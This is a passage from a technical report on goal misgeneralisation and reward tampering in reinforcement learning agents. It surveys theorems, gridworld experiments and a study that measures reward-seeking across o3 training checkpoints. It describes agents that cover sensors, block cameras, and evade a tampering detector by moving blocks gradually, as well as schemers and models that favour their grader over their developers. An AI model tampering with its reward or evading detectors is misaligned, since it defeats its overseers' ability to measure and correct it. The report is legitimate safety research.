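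These definitions treat the two goals differently. A maze is distinguishing only if pursuing the proxy can lower the agent's reward under the true goal, since only then can training discourage it. If the cheese is unreachable, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy does equally badly.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

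Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the very best one, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 concerns the case α ≤ ε. Training can then end with a policy that is best under the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short under the true one. The proof builds such a policy:

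1. In each distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is best under the proxy but falls more than C short under the true goal. In every other level, choose any behaviour that is best under the proxy.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing under the true goal.
3. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1. They make up a share α of training, so its average loss there is at most α. Since α ≤ ε, training may stop at this policy.
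4. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels, which is more than βC on average.

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how likely this is, which depends on inductive bias. An α slightly above ε may still be unsafe. The policy in the proof loses more than αC in training, so training is certain to exclude it only when αC is at least ε, which in the example requires an α of at least 4%.

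### Training on the levels that go worst

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose relies on *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary chooses the mixture of levels, Λ, that gives the agent the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary:

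min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would keep picking such mazes until the agent changed. Lazzati and Metelli also minimised a worst case, but they took it over the rewards that fit the data, whereas here the reward is fixed and the mazes vary.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Because the agent sees the level, some policy is best in every level. That policy always has zero regret, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, since some regret may then be unavoidable.

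An adversary that selected mazes for low returns would not work, because it could choose unsolvable ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Maximising regret removes the incentive to choose unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero.

### Thresholds in three grid worlds

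Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three games, each with a mouse in a small maze with randomly placed walls.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
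| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The classification is only approximate in Keys and Chests, where the best order for collecting things depends on the layout. Langosco and colleagues had already found that agents trained on levels with few keys went out of their way to collect every key when a level had more keys than chests.

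For ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used *domain randomisation*, which keeps drawing new levels in fixed proportions. When the share of distinguishing levels was below that in the table, the agents did badly under the true goal in those levels but well under the proxy. They still did well in ordinary levels, which shows that they could find their way through mazes but had learned to go to the wrong place.

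The two regret-based methods were PLR⊥ and ACCEL. PLR⊥ stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall. Both require a value for the best possible return in a level. One estimate used the highest return any earlier version of the agent had achieved there, and another used an exact calculation, which is rarely available outside simple games.

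Regret-based training usually lowered the thresholds. In Cheese in the Corner, every version avoided goal misgeneralisation with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret was robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when ACCEL estimated regret from past returns, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best return so far was below the best possible, and the regret estimate was too low.

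The thresholds also depend on how the agent receives its input. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing. The extra copies made ordinary training more likely to fail, much as the change of units did for the cleaning robot's dust sensor.

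By Theorem 1, longer training should help because it makes ε smaller. In Cheese on a Dish, it did help, but slowly, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Training can also lack informative situations because each run ends too early. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. The training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In later runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps did not do this.

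### When no training level separates the goals

If α is zero, Theorem 1 applies even when ε is zero. The policy that pursues the proxy is then exactly optimal in training, so better or longer training does not rule it out. The cleaning robot with 100 correct sensor readings is an example.

Selecting levels by regret does not help if there are no distinguishing levels to select. PLR⊥ can replay only levels it has already drawn, and the edits ACCEL made in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere, it prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original training levels never separated the goals. Theorem 2 covers this case because its adversary may choose any level, including those missing from training. In practice, developers have to build an editor that can produce those levels,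 so they must think of moving the cheese, even if they don't know that the proxy goal is reaching the corner.

Without such levels, information about the goal has to come from somewhere else. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards there. Their proprietary method used these levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, which turned out to correspond to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person then looked at an image representing each hypothesis and picked the right one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4%.

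Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, instead let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. This improved the results, but asking at random moments worked better. The uncertain agent mostly asked after reaching the end wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin.

The agent may not have represented the coin at all. Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program, in levels with moved coins, to decide when the agent should ask. When the program received the raw image, it asked 11.4% of the time with a coin in view and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one. The vault's predictor, by contrast, was supposed to represent the diamond somewhere, even if nobody could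 find it. An agent trained where the coin never moves may have no comparable representation of the coin, because its training never required it to tell the coin from the end of the level.

### A proxy in the world and a proxy in the reward

Levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy help only if the reward follows the true goal in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that real reward functions can be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption is safe for a coin and a wall, because the program awards points for reaching the coin, not the wall.

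Suppose instead that the mouse's reward comes from a pressure plate under the cheese. The agent could learn to seek the cheese or to seek the recorded reward, which it gets by pressing the plate. To separate these goals, the developers add mazes in which the plate is not under the cheese. The table shows the recorded reward for each goal, ignoring the time taken.

| Proxy goal | Level | Agent seeks the cheese | Agent pursues the proxy |
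|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Get the recorded reward | Plate under the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Get the recorded reward | Plate under another square | 0 | 1 |

Moving the cheese penalises an agent that runs to the corner, and moving the plate does the same to an agent that seeks the cheese. But an agent that seeks the recorded reward gets full reward in every level, because training uses that record to measure success.

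Misplaced plates reverse the effect of the theorems. If a share α of mazes has a misplaced plate, an agent that seeks the cheese loses at most α in recorded reward, so training may still end with a cheese-seeking policy as long as α ≤ ε. More precise training removes that possibility once ε falls below α. Regret-based training would remove it sooner, because an agent that walks past a misplaced plate has high regret according to the record, and the adversary would choose more such mazes until the agent learned to press the plate. Theorem 2 would still hold, but the high reward it guarantees in every maze would be the recorded reward. *MONA* (2025) describes a game with a similar recording error, in which an agent can earn the reward for one delivery several times by blocking a camera.

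If a person corrects the scores in mazes with a misplaced plate, pressing the plate becomes a proxy in the world, like running to the corner, and training can penalise it. But as with the cleaning robot's inspector, training still cannot distinguish a goal about the intended outcome from a goal about the corrected score. The remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, such as imitation learning and agents that plan only a short way ahead, change how the agent learns or acts rather than adding levels that would distinguish the two goals.

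This failure does not fit neatly into the usual definitions. It resembles goal misgeneralisation in that all the rewards are correct during training, when the plate is under the cheese in every maze. But when the plate moves, the agent still scores highly on the reward it trained on. Langosco and colleagues treat such a high score as a sign of a badly specified reward, because an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly.

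Agents do not necessarily learn to seek recorded reward, even when that goal fits every training level. Shah, Varma and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often by following a partner that already did so. The agent could see the rewards it had already received, so it had the information it needed to pursue reward directly. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. Visiting the spheres correctly, getting reward and following the partner had all fitted the agent's training, but it behaved as if its goal was to follow the partner.

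## Small environments that separate the sensor from the world

Researchers have built several small environments with the same flaw as the misplaced pressure plate in the thought experiment. In each one, an agent learns from an *observed reward*, which it can inflate. The researchers also keep a second score, the *true reward*, which the agent never receives. A gap between the two scores shows that the agent isn't doing what its designers wanted. Whether it also shows which goal the agent learned depends on what the agent could do during training.

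### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) puts an agent in a small garden. The agent waters a tomato by walking onto its square, and at every step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and the true reward is the number that are actually watered. If the agent steps onto the square with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered, though this waters none of them.

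Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and left out the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket and got high observed reward but low true reward.

The researchers concede that the task may seem unfair. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. An agent that wanted watered tomatoes and trusted what it saw might stand in the bucket too, so a wrong belief can produce the same behaviour as a wrong goal. The cleaning robot's situation is clearer, because it can see a dirty floor while the dust sensor reads "clean".

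### A tile that overstates its reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used an even simpler grid, with 25 tiles. One, two or four of them are goal tiles, which give a reward of 0.9 per step. Another tile gives an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Empty tiles give 0.1. The agent can move or stay put, and its only information is its position and the rewards it has received.

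The experiment compared three kinds of agent over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Softmax Q-learning chooses more randomly but favours actions with higher estimates. A *quantilising* agent picks a random tile from those whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, then goes there and stays.

| Agent | Observed, one goal tile | True, one goal tile | Observed, four goal tiles | True, four goal tiles |
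|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. Choosing uniformly at random among the high-reward tiles would earn a true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came close to 0.72 with four goal tiles, but with one goal tile and δ = 0.8 the agent did little better than softmax.

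### Why some assumption is necessary

Nothing in this grid marks the false tile as false. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Let Ṙ(s) be the true reward in state s, between 0 and 1, and let C be a *corruption function* that turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Regret is again the shortfall from the best policy, here measured in true reward. Suppose that any true reward and any corruption function are possible. Then the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

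1. Replace the true reward Ṙ(s) with 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in every state stays the same.
2. A policy therefore behaves identically in both environments. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first, it collects t − G in the second.
3. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the first environment. The most that any policy can collect in the second is t − m.
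4. The policy's regret is M − G in the first environment and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
5. Choose the first environment so that M − m is as large as possible. It is then the worst regret that any policy can have.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot determine from its data whether the shower reward is false and it should bake cakes, or the cake reward is false and it should stay in the shower.

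The theorem covers every conceivable corruption, including implausible ones, so the practical question is which assumptions rule out enough of them. Everitt and colleagues first assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Under these assumptions, even an agent that tries to maximise the true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it, can have nearly the worst possible regret when q is 2 or more. Each state is the only source of information about its own reward, so the agent can't detect a false reward by checking it against observations from other states.

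The agent benefits if it can learn about a state while in a different one. The robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If the agent can learn the reward of every state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, it can work out the whole true reward. With q = 1, three reports on the shower are enough, because at most one is wrong and the two correct ones outvote it. The bound on q matters more than the number of reports, because extra reports don't help if every informant makes the same mistake about the shower.

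Quantilising needs no second source. If an agent can stay wherever it likes and high rewards are common, a threshold of δ = 1 − √(q/n), where n is the number of states, limits its average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

The bound on regret is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. For the grid of 25 tiles, the formula gives δ = 0.8 and a regret of at most 0.36. But the guarantee does not hold for this grid because it has too few high-reward tiles, which is why the agent with one goal tile could do so badly.

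### A reward stored in two blocks

In most simulations, the agent can't alter the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead stores the reward in the simulated world. Two blocks lie on the floor of a three-dimensional room, and the distance between them along one axis is the reward. The agent can therefore change its reward by picking up or pushing a block. Moving one block affects only the next reading, while moving the other affects every later one.

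In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a floor sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored number and the true one ever differed by more than 10.

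| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental and serves as a useful baseline. The detector had ended 98% of episodes when tested on a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

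In the approval methods, a supervisor rates how good an action is in the long run, and the agent picks the highest-rated action at each step. In *decoupled approval*, the agent takes one action but asks the supervisor to rate another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Training then adjusts only the rated action.

Suppose that collecting an apple has an approval of 1, while moving a block has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the stored number. The agent takes each action half the time. With ordinary approval, the apple scores 1 and the block scores 10. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 appears in half of all ratings, whichever action the agent asked about. The apple averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the block 0 + 5 = 5, so training favours the apple.

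Decoupling is a partial exception to the rule that training can't count against the goal of a high recorded reward. It works because the record that scores an action is independent of that action's effect on the record. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If an agent could raise only the ratings for tampering, the method could fail, and if it could overwrite every rating with the same number, there would be nothing to learn from. Decoupling also doesn't distinguish wanting apples from wanting to do whatever the supervisor approves of. In these experiments the approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the supervisor was unusually well informed.

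### Older and newer grids

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a grid with a camera in *A toy model of the control problem*. *DQN agent in toy control problem* implements his idea with a 5 × 7 grid, six movable boxes, a hole, and a camera that watches the bottom row. The designers want only one box in the hole. In *Toy model of the AI control problem: animated version*, the robot's behaviour changes as its table of action values covers longer plans. At a depth of 20, it blocks the camera and pushes every box into the hole. Armstrong gave the robot a goal slightly different from the designers', so the example shows when deception helps a robot achieve such a goal, but not how a robot would acquire one.

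*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an environment very close to this report's cleaning robot example. A 5 × 5 room has four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The observed reward counts the squares that don't register as dirty, up to 24, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. After 500 episodes of training on the observed reward, a standard deep Q-network scored 23 on it by covering two patches with rugs, and it delivered no dirt to the bin. The count starts at 20, so the third point presumably came from dirt that the robot picked up and never delivered, though Osei's own tally lists a gain of only two.

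Osei then penalised the robot for using rugs and for ending an episode still holding dirt, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning. The robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four patches. In this grid, the gain in observed reward always equals deliveries plus penalised events, so the penalty measures exactly the gap between observed and true reward. But Osei had to know every way to cheat to write that penalty, which gives training the information about the true outcome that the sensor leaves out.

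A low true score doesn't always mean that an agent has learned to tamper. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) adds a free action that resets the reward signal in a task where an agent needs a key to open a door. With this action, the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4 out of 20. Yet late in training the agents used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour was still close to random. The shortcut had disrupted their learning, but they didn't seem to have learned to seek the reset. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which gives agents a similar tampering action on two tasks, also found nearly random behaviour.

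A low rate of tampering also doesn't always mean that an agent has the right goal. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the grids of Leike and colleagues to language models as text, without telling them the objective. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it seems to have left the bucket alone, but an agent that watered well could reach about 15. In another grid, where a good agent doesn't resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

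### What an exploited bucket shows

A2C and Rainbow could step into the bucket throughout training, and they received more reward whenever they did. An agent that learns to stand there has learned what training rewarded. This shows that ordinary algorithms find such exploits, and it lets researchers compare remedies. But the training data always distinguished the two goals. It was evidence against the goal of watering tomatoes, just as the automatic scores were evidence against the goal of clean floors once the robot's developers taped over the sensor.

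Such an agent might have learned only to go to the bucket's square, without having any goal about what it sees. Researchers could check this by replacing the bucket at test time with one that has no effect.

An experiment must meet three conditions to reveal which of two equivalent goals an agent learned. During training, while it is being rewarded, the agent must be unable to reach any case where the two goals disagree. During the test, with learning switched off, it must be able to reach such a case. It must also be capable, in that case, of tampering if it learned the signal goal and of doing the task if it learned the outcome goal.

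| Environment | Disagreement case out of reach in training? | Does the agent know what tampering does? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes and bucket | No | Partly, since the bucket also alters its view |
| Tile with a false reward | No | No, since nothing marks the reward as false |
| Reward stored in blocks | No | It learns the effect on its reward |
| Blocks, hole and camera | No | Yes |
| Cleaning grid with rugs | No | It learns the effect on its reward |
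| Door and key with a reset action | No | Doubtful, given the near-random behaviour |
| Language models in text grids | Unknown, since their earlier training isn't public | Sometimes not |

All the environments where an agent trains from scratch fail the first condition. CoinRun and the cheese mazes come closer to meeting all three, but they separate two places in a level rather than a sensor from what it measures.

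The closest match among the sensor environments is a set of four grids in Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The agent first trains in a "Safe" version where it cannot cheat, such as a garden without a bucket, and then moves to the full version, where ordinary learning soon leads it to the exploit. The proposed method checks surprising new experiences before the agent learns from them. It predicts how the agent would behave after training with and without the experience, scores both behaviors using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if training on it would lower the score. The resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

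Two details weaken this success as evidence that training in the Safe version produces an outcome goal. In the tomato garden, Opryshko and colleagues gave the method a model of the garden in which the bucket doesn't distort the view, so information about the real tomatoes came from outside the training data. In another grid, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and in the Safe version the supervisor is always there. The agent's reward estimate went on penalising the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. That is the intended generalisation, but because the supervisor was never absent in training, nothing there would have made the estimate depend on the supervisor's presence.

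Opryshko and colleagues also include a "Frozen" agent, which stops learning before it enters the full version. This meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because an agent that has never seen a bucket can't know what one does. If it walks past one, it could have either goal.

The third condition also matters for a larger argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that tampering is the "uniquely correct" way for an AI trained on rewards to generalise, because the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that takes over the reward mechanism. It then considers whether an AI that never tampered in training because people were watching could still work out that tampering would earn more reward. A capable one probably could. But this shows only what an agent that wants reward would do, not whether training produces such an agent.

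### A minimal experiment

A better test must teach the agent what tampering does without rewarding the agent in cases where the sensor and the world disagree. One way is to let it learn how the room works in episodes without reward.

The room is a 5 × 5 grid with three patches of dirt in random places. A sensor on the wall has a lamp that is green when it detects no dirt and red when it does. The robot sees the whole room, including the dirt and the lamp. It can move, sweep, carry objects and pull a lever, and each episode lasts 30 steps. Training has two parts:

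1. In *unscored* episodes, the robot tries out actions and learns to predict what happens next. It encounters a cover that turns the lamp green when placed on the sensor, a dummy cover that has no effect, smudged sensors whose lamps stay red until someone covers them, and a lever that washes the floor.
2. In *scored* episodes, the sensor always works, and the covers and the lever are in view but behind glass. The robot receives 1 point for every step on which the floor is clean, which is also every step on which the lamp is green. It learns to predict this reward from what it sees.

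The robot plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Its model of the room was trained on many examples of dirty floors with green lamps, but its reward model was trained on no scored examples of them, so the two goals fit the scores equally well.

To test the robot, the developers switch off learning and put it in three situations. Suppose sweeping the floor takes 15 steps and covering the sensor takes 5. In a dirty room with a working sensor, sweeping earns 15 points under either goal, while covering the sensor earns 25 under the signal goal and nothing under the outcome goal.

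| Learned goal | Dirty room, sensor already covered | Clean room, smudged sensor, cover at hand | Dirty room, working sensor, cover at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor is clean | Sweeps | Does nothing | Sweeps |
| Lamp is green | Does nothing | Covers the sensor | Covers the sensor |
| Both at once | Sweeps | Covers the sensor | Sweeps |
| Either one | Does nothing | Does nothing | Covers the sensor |

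The third situation alone would not distinguish a robot whose goal is a clean floor from one that has both goals, so the test also needs the other two. None of the three can reveal a goal about the number the training program records, because the robot has no access to that number.

The developers check that the robot can do both tasks by replacing the learned reward with a handwritten one. The robot should cover the sensor when the reward is "the lamp is green" and sweep when it is "the floor is clean". If it fails at either, the corresponding result in the main test is uninformative. The developers can also train two comparison groups with a few cases where the lamp doesn't match the floor, scored by the state of the floor for one group and by the lamp for the other. The test should detect the outcome goal in the first group and the signal goal in the second.

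Novelty needs separate controls, because the robot may be drawn to unfamiliar things or avoid them:

- If the robot puts the dummy on the sensor as often as the real cover, it is probably just attracted to covers.
- In a dirty room with the lever at hand, both goals favour pulling the lever, which is quicker than sweeping. A robot that sweeps anyway may be avoiding new methods or following a habit, so its failure to use the cover would not be evidence of an outcome goal.
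- A clean room with a covered sensor deserves full reward under both goals. If the reward model gives it a low value, the model is reacting to the cover itself.

If 50 robots trained with different seeds split between the first two rows of the table, the learning method doesn't strongly favor either goal. If nearly all of them fall in one row, it strongly favors that goal, at least for this network and this room. The developers should then repeat the experiment with the lamp larger or smaller in the robot's input. Like the extra copies of the dish's position in the cheese mazes, a larger lamp might lead training to produce a robot that covers sensors instead of one that cleans floors.

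## OpenAI's o3 training run: following the grader or the developer

The robot in the proposed experiment had no access to the number that the training program records, so the robot could not pursue it. A large language model, however, is trained on text about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts, so it could infer what its grader is likely to reward and aim for that. Researchers disagree about whether training makes this likely.

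### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly value reward. By Turner's test, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't have both.

The argument starts from the premise that, during training, reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. If the robot was attending to the trash and the can, training strengthens its habits of spotting trash and carrying it to the can. Training strengthens thoughts about the button only if they were already guiding the robot. If the room has blue walls, putting trash away is also followed by the sight of blue walls in every episode, and Turner sees no more reason to expect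 a goal about reward than a goal about blue walls. A robot that later learns what the button does would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press it again and put away less trash.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

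Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will select the first strategy over time. Trying to complete the task could do as well only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating. Steven Byrnes replied that training does not always produce the policy with slightly higher reward, because the learning method may be biased towards the other one.

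Much of this dispute is about how often reward fails to match success at the task during training. If the two always match, both strategies earn the same reward and only inductive bias can favour one. If they sometimes differ, the recorded rewards count against the outcome goal, as the sensor's labels did for the cleaning robot. Turner also makes two caveats that matter for language models. Training on many different tasks might favour thinking about reward, since solving mazes and writing sonnets have little else in common, and the essay does not analyse pretrained models.

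Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extends the selection argument in *Fitness-Seekers*. It considers reward-seeking plausible because the goal is simple and works throughout training, but points out that several similar goals are just as simple and work just as well. It calls models with such goals *fitness-seekers*. One kind aims for high reward in the current episode. Another pursues only the return credited to its current action, which is equivalent when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. A third aims to be the model that developers keep and deploy, and would give up reward to achieve that.

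Redwood Research contrasts all of these with *schemers*, which want to be deployed to serve some further goal. A schemer must also reason that it should behave well only while this serves its long-term goal. Training never uses that extra reasoning, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research stresses that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

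Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure this tendency in a real training run. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring script in a test, or a monitor on a deployed model.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developers. More training cases may not help distinguish them, as with the mouse that pressed the plate. Højmark and colleagues therefore leave the task as it is and make the model believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

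The easiest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. A copy of the model saved late in training (a late checkpoint) answered 4. But capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. One model took the stated preference for a trap. Another chose the style users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward that, which makes a reward-seeker look like a model that serves users.

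The study instead uses *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented documents until it treats their content as fact:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to ordinary for-loops.
2. A language model turns this description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They describe what the grader rewards and never how AI models respond, so the trained model has no behaviour to imitate.
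3. The researchers produce a matching set in which another authority prefers for-loops, and finetune one copy of the model on both sets.
4. They finetune a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that prefers for-loops and an authority that prefers comprehensions.
5. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The experiment includes a second authority because an earlier version without one failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily infer this if the documents also describe users who want the opposite.

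### The grader gap

Let G be the grader, D the other authority, f a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its opposite. In their own summary of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if both copies use them in 80% of their solutions.

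Percentage points can hide an effect when a feature is already very common. Rates of 98% and 90% differ by only 8 points, but the odds of using a comprehension differ by a factor of 49/9, the same as for rates of 70% and 30%. The main results therefore use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which give a gap of about 1.7 in both cases.

A simple model shows what the gap measures. Suppose that a model's log-odds of using comprehensions start at c, that the grader's preference moves them by g in its own direction, and that the other authority's preference moves them by d. The first copy then has log-odds of c + g − d and the second c − g + d, so the gap is

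(c + g − d) − (c − g + d) = 2(g − d)

The model's own taste, c, cancels out, so the gap is the difference between the two authorities' influence on the model. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it follows both equally. A growing gap could mean that the grader's influence has grown or that the other authority's has shrunk.

### Coding style over the run

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model released in 2025. The study used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused part of its reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The three style choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or stops at them. The authorities were the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each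 pair required 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 finetuned models per checkpoint.

All of these models then took 14 coding evaluations, including the study's four original tests. The other ten put a coding task inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but measured only the code's style. Averaged over all 14, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew.

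| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase is clear on average but uneven, and in one cell the gap probably shrank. The probabilities somewhat overstate the certainty because they account for chance differences between a model's responses but not for differences between finetuning runs, and each setting had only one run. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, though the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

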